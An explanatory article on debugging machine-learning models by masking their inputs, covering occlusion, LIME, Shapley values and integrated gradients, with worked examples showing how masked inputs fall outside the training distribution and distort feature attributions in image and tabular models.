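# Debugging Models by Masking Their Inputs: Out-of-Distribution Errors and How to Audit for Them

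## What does a perturbation-based debugger do to an input?

Perturbation-based debugging is a way to diagnose a machine-learning model by changing parts of an input and comparing the model's outputs before and after. It works without access to the model's internals and requires only the ability to run it, so the same procedure applies to a neural network that labels photographs, a language model that sorts messages and a set of decision trees that scores patients. The best-known tools are occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

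Model debugging means finding out why a model failed, or whether it relies on something it should not. Accuracy figures can hide both. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a model trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The model labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model's accuracy was 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, split evenly between the classes.

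In a second, more famous case from the same paper, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small and the flaw was planted, so the result is best read as a demonstration that such a tool can expose this type of fault.

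*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. To test whether the model depends on the owner, someone can cover the owner and run the model again. If the output for "dog" hardly changes, the owner contributed little to it, but if it drops sharply, the model may have learned to associate dogs with people. Covering the snout instead tests how much the prediction depends on the snout.

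### Terms

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier usually first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities add up to one, the probability of "dog" can fall merely because the logit for "cat" rose. A debugger may track either the logit or the probability.

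A feature is the unit that the debugger hides or keeps: a patch of pixels, a word, or a column of a table. A mask records which features stay, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each one removed. The fill is whatever stands in for a removed feature. *The Query Channel* (2026) puts LIME and a widely used version of SHAP into one formula, which covers the simplest case, a fixed fill:

$$x^{(t)} = x \odot z_t + b \odot (1 - z_t)$$

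Here $x$ is the original input, $z_t$ is the mask for the $t$-th run, $b$ is the fill, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, if a table row has the values (5, 3, 8), the mask is (1, 0, 1) and the fill is all zeros, the model receives (5, 0, 8).

A model's training distribution is the population its training examples came from, with its typical contents and their frequencies. An out-of-distribution input is unlike that population, such as a page of sheet music given to a model trained on pet photographs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) point out in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that masked inputs often differ substantially from the training data. A fill can mislead for this reason.

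A debugger needs a fill because most models accept only complete inputs. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has no way to mark a pixel as unknown, so the debugger has to define what removing one means. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods face this problem and differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine (for instance, the probability of one class for one input, or the average error over a whole data set), and how they summarise the results. The summary is usually an attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. The three choices are independent of each other, and the paper recombined them to create more than 60 new methods.

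### Occlusion

One invented example will serve for all three procedures. Suppose the photograph of the dog and its owner has three features: the dog's head, its body and the owner. There are eight ways to keep or hide them, and the classifier gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Features kept | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Head | 0.70 |
| Body | 0.50 |
| Owner | 0.10 |
| Head and body | 0.80 |
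| Head and owner | 0.80 |
| Body and owner | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Occlusion removes one feature, records the drop in the output, puts the feature back and moves on to the next. Hiding the head lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, so the head scores 0.40. Hiding only the body or only the owner lowers it to 0.80, so each scores 0.10.

The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or just used its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting map showed where covering the image lowered that probability most. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square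 hid the face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball".

Occlusion needs only one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. However, it can underrate a feature when other features carry much of the same information. In the table above, the body on its own raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, yet its occlusion score is no higher than the owner's, because the head makes up for most of the body's absence. Measuring such contributions requires removing features in combination.

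### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes features in random combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. The steps are these:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks. LIME first picks how many parts to keep and then picks which ones.
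3. Build the masked copy for each mask, run the model on it and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear function of the mask, $g(z) = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + \dots + b_d z_d$, that makes the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. Limit the number of parts with a non-zero coefficient so that a person can read the result.

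The coefficient $b_i$ is the attribution of part $i$. It estimates how much the output rises when that part is present.

Three features give only eight copies, so there is no need to sample, and the fit is easy to do by hand if all eight carry equal weight. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. For the head these averages are 0.80 and 0.30, so its coefficient is 0.50. For the body they are 0.675 and 0.425, which gives 0.25, and for the owner 0.575 and 0.525, which gives 0.05. The body's coefficient is five times the owner's, whereas occlusion gave them the same score.

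The weights in step 4 matter because they affect the scores the fit returns. If only the complete photograph and the three copies with a single part missing had nonzero weight, the fit would return exactly the occlusion scores of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The linear function is only an approximation of the model. With equal weights, its constant term is 0.15, so it gives 0.95 for the complete photograph, while the model's actual output is 0.90.

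Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then counted how many of those words each explanation method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often had no effect. However, LIME needs many more runs of the model, and in 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception.

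### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a classifier, the features are the players, a set of features that the mask keeps is a coalition, and the output is the payoff. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

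Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value function $v$ gives the model's output when only a given set of features is known. The difference in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, or how much the output changes when $i$ is added to $S$.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the fraction as a probability. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore feature $i$'s average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

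The three features can be added in six orders. In two of them, the dog's body comes first and raises the output from 0.10 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.40. In one order it follows only the head and adds 0.10, and in another it follows only the owner and adds 0.40. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.10. Its average contribution is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 6, or 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the head and 0.05 for the owner.

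These three values add up to 0.80, the gap between the output with everything kept (0.90) and the output with everything hidden (0.10). The occlusion scores add up to only 0.60. Shapley values always add up to this gap, a property known as efficiency. They also give equal credit to features that make equal contributions everywhere, and none to a feature that never changes the output. When two games are added together, each feature's shares add as well. No other rule for dividing the payoff has all four properties. The values match the equal-weight LIME coefficients here because the features in this example interact only in pairs; they can differ when larger groups interact.

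The obstacle is cost. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, which for 20 features is already more than a million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way to reuse LIME's regression. They worked out the weights for which the linear fit returns the Shapley values exactly, and then estimated that fit from a sample of masks. For a coalition of $k$ features the weight is

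$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty coalition, so the fitted function has to match the model at those two points. This procedure, Kernel SHAP, belongs to a wider family called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

Nothing in the Shapley formula settles what $v$ should be. Consider a model that predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and a coalition that keeps only the age, 80. There are three common definitions of the output:

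- The single-reference value puts in one fixed blood pressure, such as the average over all patients, and runs the model once: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of hidden features.
- The marginal value runs the model many times with blood pressures from patients of every age and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- The conditional value averages only over blood pressures that occur among 80-year-olds: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

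Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. It is hard to estimate, so in practice they treated the features as independent, which turns it into the marginal version. If the model is also linear, a single run with the average values is enough. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions coincide only when the features are independent. Otherwise they lead to different Shapley values for the same model and patient.

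### Integrated gradients

A fourth procedure hides nothing outright but still depends on a reference input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

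The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference. For images, the reference is usually an all-black picture. The scores can depend heavily on which reference is used. For example, if a model multiplies two numbers and the input is (1, 1), each number gets half the credit with a reference of (0, 0), but the second number gets all of it with a reference of (1, 0).

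### The usual fills

Every one of these procedures therefore requires a choice about how to represent a missing part of the input. In occlusion, the choice is the colour of the square, and in LIME it is the content of a switched-off part. For Shapley values, the choice is made inside $v$, and for integrated gradients it is made in $x'$. Decker and colleagues make the dependence explicit for LIME and Shapley values by writing both as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of the model's outputs on masked inputs. In the dog example, seven of the eight outputs depend partly on the fill, and the other comes from the unaltered photograph.

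The common options depend on the type of data:

| Input | Fill | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Constant colour | Black, grey or randomly coloured pixels in the hidden region |
| Image | Local average | The mean colour of neighbouring pixels |
| Image | Blur | A smoothed version of the hidden region |
| Image | Noise | Random pixel values |
| Image | Generated content | A plausible completion from a second model |
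| Text | Deletion | The sentence without the word |
| Text | Placeholder | A mask token or a dummy word |
| Text | Zero embedding | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word inside the network |
| Table | Constant | Zero, or the column's average |
| Table | Marginal draw | Values from randomly chosen rows of the data |
| Table | Conditional draw | Values from rows that resemble the one under study |

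Current work still uses the simplest of these. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) tested medical models on all three types of data, using black patches for scans, the string UNKWORDS for words in exam questions, and column averages for patient records.

Some entries in the table need qualification. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, so zero on their network's scale is an average colour, not black. In medical data, zero may be a meaningful reading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where a level of zero would be fatal. Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed only if the output no longer depends on its value. Blurring fails this condition because a blurred region still carries traces of the original pixels. LIME's default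 for tables also fails it, because it replaces a value with a draw from the *other* values in that column, so the draw depends on the value it replaced.

Some of the earliest Shapley-based methods avoided fills by training a separate model for every subset of features. With 20 features, that would take more than a million models, only one of which would be the model that needs debugging.

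## Why do masked inputs fall outside what the model was trained on?

Masked inputs fall outside the training distribution for three reasons. The value used to fill the masked region may never occur in the training data, it may be an ordinary value that contradicts the unmasked features, or the outline of the masked region may itself form a pattern. A single mask can cause all three problems. For example, a black rectangle over the owner in the dog photograph adds a patch of uniform black, leaves two hands holding a dog with nobody behind them, and adds four straight edges.

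### Unfamiliar values

Photographs often contain black pixels, but rarely a 16 by 16 block of exactly equal ones, because even a dark shadow varies a little. Similarly, a text classifier trained on complete sentences has not been trained to label sentences containing a mask token, even if its underlying language model was trained on that token earlier.

Pixels replaced with an average value are also easy to detect. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) replaced some pixels in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set with the data set's average colour. They then trained a network of only three layers to tell the replaced pixels from the original ones, and its error rate was almost zero.

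The fill itself may also look like something the model has learned to recognize. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out the main object in photographs and ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on the results. When the object was a prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often classified the image as "black grouse".

### Impossible combinations

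Filling a gap with real values from other examples can still produce unrealistic combinations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. An age of 9 and the employment status "retired" are both realistic values, but they can't describe the same person.

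The same thing happens with images of handwritten digits. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes a digit in which every pixel is either on or off, keeps some of the pixels and fills in the rest from other digits. Both pixel values are common in the training data, but the combined image may not look like any digit. The "data manifold" in the title is the region of input space where real examples lie, and many papers call inputs outside it "off-manifold".

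This fault is easy to miss because it does not show up in any single column. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, two columns each run evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. When the columns are plotted against each other, the real cases form a narrow band along the diagonal. Shuffling one column scatters many of them into the empty corners, where one value is near 0 and the other near 1. Each column still contains the same values, so its average, range and histogram are unchanged.

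### The outline of the mask

Removing an object precisely requires a mask of the same shape, and that shape can reveal what the object was. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, masking a pair of sunglasses exactly leaves a sunglasses-shaped patch in the picture.

Rong and colleagues tested how much information a mask's outline can carry. They made masks from the pixels that several attribution methods ranked highest, then trained a classifier on the masks alone, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. Because this classifier was trained on masks, its accuracy shows that the outlines contain information about the class, but not whether an ordinary model uses it.

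Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way can use a mask's outline to recognise the object underneath. They covered each object along its exact outline and measured accuracy, then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured again. The broken mask has the same colour and area but no longer has the object's shape. It also uncovers parts of the object, which tends to raise accuracy, so the change in accuracy has to be compared across masking methods. Their own method, layer masking, keeps the hidden region out of the network's calculations. It gave the lowest average accuracy under the exact outline and the highest under the broken one. Black and grey fills gave a smaller gap, which suggests that the network was using the outline.

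The difference was especially large for sunglasses and obelisks, probably partly because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Whatever the cause, someone debugging the network who masks the sunglasses and finds that it still predicts "sunglasses" would wrongly conclude that it relies on the face around them.

### Why training leaves the output open

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error on $N$ examples as small as possible:

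$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\bigl(y_n, f_\theta(x_n)\bigr)$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct answer for example $x_n$, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from it. An input unlike any of the $N$ examples does not appear in the sum. Two models that agree on every example but differ on masked inputs therefore have the same average error, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

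Held-out test data cannot distinguish the two models either, because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes the extreme case of a model that matches the true function wherever there are data. Its training and test errors are both zero, but its Shapley values can be very different from those of the true function.

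A fixed model returns the same output each time it is given the same masked input, but that output depends on things other than the training data, such as the type of model, its starting parameters and the kinds of function that the training procedure tends to produce. If an input differs only slightly from real ones, a smooth model's output will usually stay close to outputs that the training data constrain, but hiding half an image or a decisive column changes the input too much to rely on this.

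A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose an alarm system has two sensors, A and B, each reading 0 or 1, that always agree in the data. The data then contains only (0, 0), where the correct output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 1. Four simple models fit both cases perfectly. The last two columns show how much the output drops from its value at (1, 1) when one sensor's reading is set to 0.

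| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Drop when A is hidden | Drop when B is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion gives different scores to four models that behave identically on every real case. The scores suggest that both sensors matter in one model, neither matters in another, only A matters in a third, and only B matters in the fourth. The models would behave differently if a sensor broke, so whether a score is wrong depends on what the debugger wants to know. But no amount of data like these could have shown which score to expect.

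Shapley values do not remove the problem. Let $p$ be the model's output at (1, 0) and $q$ its output at (0, 1), with 0 as the fill. Averaging over the two orders in which the sensors can arrive gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{1 + q - p}{2}$$

The two scores add up to 1, as efficiency requires, but the split between them depends only on $p$ and $q$. "A and B" and "A or B" both get (0.5, 0.5), while "A alone" gets (1, 0) and "B alone" gets (0, 1). If the model can output any number, $p$ could be 10 and $q$ could be −10. The scores would then be 10.5 and −9.5, although the model would still be correct on every real case.

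The conditional value function never uses $p$ or $q$, because knowing that A reads 1 implies that B does too. If the two real cases are equally common, it gives each sensor 0.25 under all four models, including the one that ignores B. The scores therefore no longer depend on missing data, but they can't be used to tell the models apart.

### What shuffled columns do to importance scores

Real data seldom contain perfectly duplicate columns, but strongly correlated columns are common. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) studies how these correlations affect permutation importance, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The method shuffles one column across the rows of a data set, runs the model on the altered rows and records how much the average error rises. Shuffling draws the column's values from their marginal distribution, ignoring the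 other columns. Like marginal Shapley values, it can therefore make the model extrapolate, which means producing outputs for inputs beyond the region that the data cover.

The researchers generated data from an equation, so they knew the true relationship:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0\,X_6 + 0.5\,X_7 + 0.8\,X_8 + 1.2\,X_9 + 1.5\,X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. The first two features were either independent or had a correlation of up to 0.9. Hooker and colleagues fitted linear models, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. At high correlations, the machine-learning models tended to rank $X_1$ and $X_2$ higher, although the coefficients in the equation had not changed.

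Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with 2,000 cases each and measured the distortion against a reference value, which counts only the information that a feature adds to the other nine. For $X_1$ and $X_2$, the reference is 0.167 when they are independent but 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, just above the value for the useless $X_6$. At the higher correlation, ordinary permutation scores for the linear model and the neural network stayed close to 0.167, about five times the reference, while the forest's scores rose.

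Extrapolation explains only part of that gap. For a linear function, permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how correlated the features are. With a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1/12, that is 0.167. The linear model had learned the equation almost exactly, so its outputs on the shuffled rows were close to correct. Its score differs from the reference because permutation importance measures how strongly the output responds to $X_1$, while the reference measures what $X_1$ alone contributes. The forest's rise is different because its outputs on the shuffled rows did not follow the equation.

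Hooker and colleagues traced this to the way trees make predictions. They fitted 100 forests to data in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ was irrelevant but closely correlated with it. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. The shuffled case (0.1, 0.9) is far from the diagonal where the data lie, but its rectangle must still contain some training cases, which may be near (0.1, 0.1) or near (0.9, 0.9). If half of the trees use cases near the first point and half use cases near the second, the forest predicts about 0.5, although the correct value is 0.1. The prediction therefore changes with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ appear important.

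Neural networks failed in another way. One hundred small networks trained on the same kind of data gave sharply different outputs for inputs away from the diagonal. Shuffling then raises the error because the outputs vary from network to network, even if their average is roughly right.

Shuffling sometimes affects another model more than the forest. Borgonovo and colleagues also predicted house values from the Boston Housing data, which have 506 entries and 13 features. Their most accurate model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had always predicted the average. When they restricted the shuffle to keep each value consistent with the other columns, the error rose by only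 0.72.

SHAP values for the same regression were equally implausible. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property-tax feature received a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions behind it was about −1,000. A product of two features can become huge when it combines values that never occur together. The random forest was much less affected because it can only average outcomes in its training data. The neural network fell between the two. Its leading features stayed the same, but the score of one was about 300% higher without the restriction.

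The type of model thus affects the attribution even when predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 data sets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between, for example, a tree-based and a linear model. This fits the sensor example, although the comparison does not show how much of the disagreement comes from inputs outside the training data.

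### Alternatives to free shuffling

Hooker and colleagues proposed four replacements:

- Conditional importance replaces the column with random values that are plausible given the row's other features, and runs the original model.
- Dropped-variable importance deletes the column and trains a new model without it.
- Permute-and-relearn importance shuffles the column and trains a new model on the result.
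- Condition-and-relearn importance fills the column with conditional values and trains a new model on those.

In simulations with 200 cases per data set, all four methods produced nearly the same ranking for every type of model, and all lowered the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when the two were correlated. On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, a random forest's standard permutation scores made temperature look important, but permute-and-relearn importance ranked it quite low.

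These methods take more work because they require training a new model, estimating how the features depend on each other, or both. They can also give low scores to features that matter jointly. In the alarm system, a new model trained without sensor A would lose nothing, because B carries the same information, and the same is true of removing B. Both sensors would score zero even though the system has no other inputs. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then training again. Except for conditional importance, these methods also have a drawback for debugging, because they test a newly trained model instead of the one that failed.

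The researchers exempted LIME from their criticism because it examines a model's behavior near real inputs. That is reasonable for small changes, but LIME for images and text removes whole parts of the input at once. Jain and colleagues found that when parts of an image are removed, convolutional networks seem to base their predictions on the masking pattern.

### Measuring the distance from the data

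Several statistics measure how far a set of masked inputs lies from real ones. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of the $n$ real examples and averages the bumps:

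$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

$K_h$ is the bump and $h$ is its width. A masked input in a region with few real examples gets a low density, which researchers usually report as a logarithm.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions, here $P$ for the masked inputs and $Q$ for the real ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

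The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when $P$ puts weight on inputs that are rare under $Q$. It is infinite if $P$ includes an input that is impossible under $Q$, so in practice the result depends on how the researcher estimates and smooths the two distributions.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no density. It uses a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two inputs:

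$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, z)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real inputs, while $z$ and $z'$ are masked ones. If masked inputs resemble real ones as closely as the inputs within each group resemble one another, the terms cancel.

Zheng and colleagues compared three simple fills on four artificial data sets. These are the results for one of them, SeqComb-UV:

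| Fill | Log density (higher is closer) | KL divergence (lower is closer) | MMD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Average | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random values from the data | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |

Masked inputs filled with random values are the furthest from the data by density and KL divergence, but by far the closest by MMD. The same was true on a second data set, FreqShapes. On a third, LowVar, inputs filled with the average were closest on all three measures. Calling a fill "in-distribution" therefore means little without stating the measure and its settings.

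Another approach is to train a classifier to separate real inputs from altered ones. The three-layer network that picked out replaced pixels is one example. Taufiq and colleagues use such a classifier to identify the region the data cover, then exclude inputs outside it from the Shapley calculation.

None of these measures involves the model under study. The input (1, 0) is equally far from the data for all four alarm models, yet two of them output 0 and the other two output 1. Distance also does not predict how much damage a shuffle does. The same kind of shuffle ruined the housing regression but had little effect on the forest. A large distance is a warning that the data do not support the output, though the output may still be sensible. Even at a small distance, the output may be unreliable, because a model can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

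Borgonovo and colleagues compare the model's predictions on real and altered rows. For the housing regression, free shuffling gave the predictions a long, heavy tail, which the restricted shuffle reduced. The comparison exposes absurd outputs, such as a house worth −1,000, but not arbitrary outputs that look normal. For example, all four alarm models return 0 or 1 even for the two inputs that never occur.

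## How badly does masking mislead the debugging of image models?

Masking can make the diagnosis of an ordinary convolutional network almost worthless, though it usually harms the diagnosis of a vision transformer much less. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 study by Jain and colleagues, which introduced the term "missingness bias" for a systematic distortion of a model's outputs caused by the way a debugger removes features, rather than by the loss of the information in them.

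The study compared two classifiers of similar size on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. ViT-S (22 million) is a vision transformer, which treats the picture as a set of patches. The researchers trained both on photographs altered only by random cropping and mirroring, so the training pictures had no masked areas.

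They then divided each of 10,000 test photographs into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. They removed the patches step by step and recorded the predicted class at each step. For ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for ViT-S they deleted them (token dropping). They removed patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first. A salient patch is one whose pixels strongly affect a ResNet-50's output. Such patches tend to lie on the main object, while less salient ones tend to lie in the background.

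### Token dropping

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and its position. From then on, the model works on the set of tokens and does not reassemble the picture. In each attention layer, a token collects information from the others through a weighted average:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

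Here $S$ is the set of tokens present, $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ contributes, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 however many tokens there are. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, deleting the last one leaves weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

Token dropping uses this property. The debugger deletes the hidden region's tokens after the model adds their positions and before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and no fill enters the calculation.

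A convolutional network can't skip masked pixels. Its filters multiply each value in a small neighbourhood by a fixed weight and add up the results, so every position needs a number. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the abrupt change between the picture and the fill activates the filters that respond to edges.

Token dropping can remove only whole tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that overlapped the region they wanted to hide. The remaining set is also unlike the training data, because ViT-S always received all 196 tokens during training. Dropping tokens removes the fill and its edges, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model behaves sensibly on the tokens that remain.

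### What happened to the predictions

One test photograph shows a flatworm. When some of its patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

The same thing happened across the data set. When half of each photograph was black, in randomly placed patches, ResNet-50's predictions piled up in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A picture covered in scattered black squares does look somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues measured the pile-up by entropy:

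$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of photographs that the model assigns to class $c$. Predictions spread evenly over 1,000 classes have an entropy of about 6.9, while predictions spread evenly over only ten have an entropy of 2.3. ResNet-50's entropy fell steeply as more patches turned black, but ViT-S's stayed high.

ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. The better explanation is that the black patches themselves changed the predictions, since ViT-S kept its predictions even after losing large parts of the same photographs in the same order. Someone who took the ResNet-50 result at face value would instead conclude that the network depends heavily on backgrounds.

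A changed prediction can still be reasonable, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. To check for this, the researchers compared old and new labels using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to what the picture showed, while ViT-S's new labels were still related to its old ones.

These results held for several other convolutional networks, including Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. They also held when the fill was the average colour or a random colour for each image or pixel. The bias was smaller with blurring, which leaves traces of the hidden region, and with very large patches.

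Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the question about the dog and its owner. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a data set of everyday scenes. They then removed the people from 21,634 pictures, except where they overlapped another labelled object, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. ViT-S's lists changed less than ResNet-50's. Someone debugging the ResNet with black patches would therefore be more likely to report that its recognition of dogs or bicycles depends on people.

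### How much the pattern of the mask matters

Balasubramanian and Feizi confirmed the effect on a ResNet-50 and showed that it depends strongly on the shape of the hidden pieces. They compared small squares with irregular segments that follow the contents of the picture, which they found with the Quickshift algorithm. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of the picture hidden, so a higher number means accuracy held up better.

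| Pieces hidden | Order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 squares | Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| 16 by 16 squares | Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Quickshift segments | Random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Quickshift segments | Most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

Hiding the most informative parts of an image first should hurt accuracy most, and it did with irregular segments. With small black squares, however, random removal lowered accuracy more than removing the object itself. The most informative squares are usually adjacent and form one large blot, while random squares form a grid-like pattern. Hiding the most informative parts first again hurt accuracy most under layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method.

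Jain and colleagues' main experiment used small scattered squares and was therefore close to a worst case for a convolutional network. They also tested irregular segments and still found a significant bias. And LIME does produce such scattered patterns when its features are small squares.

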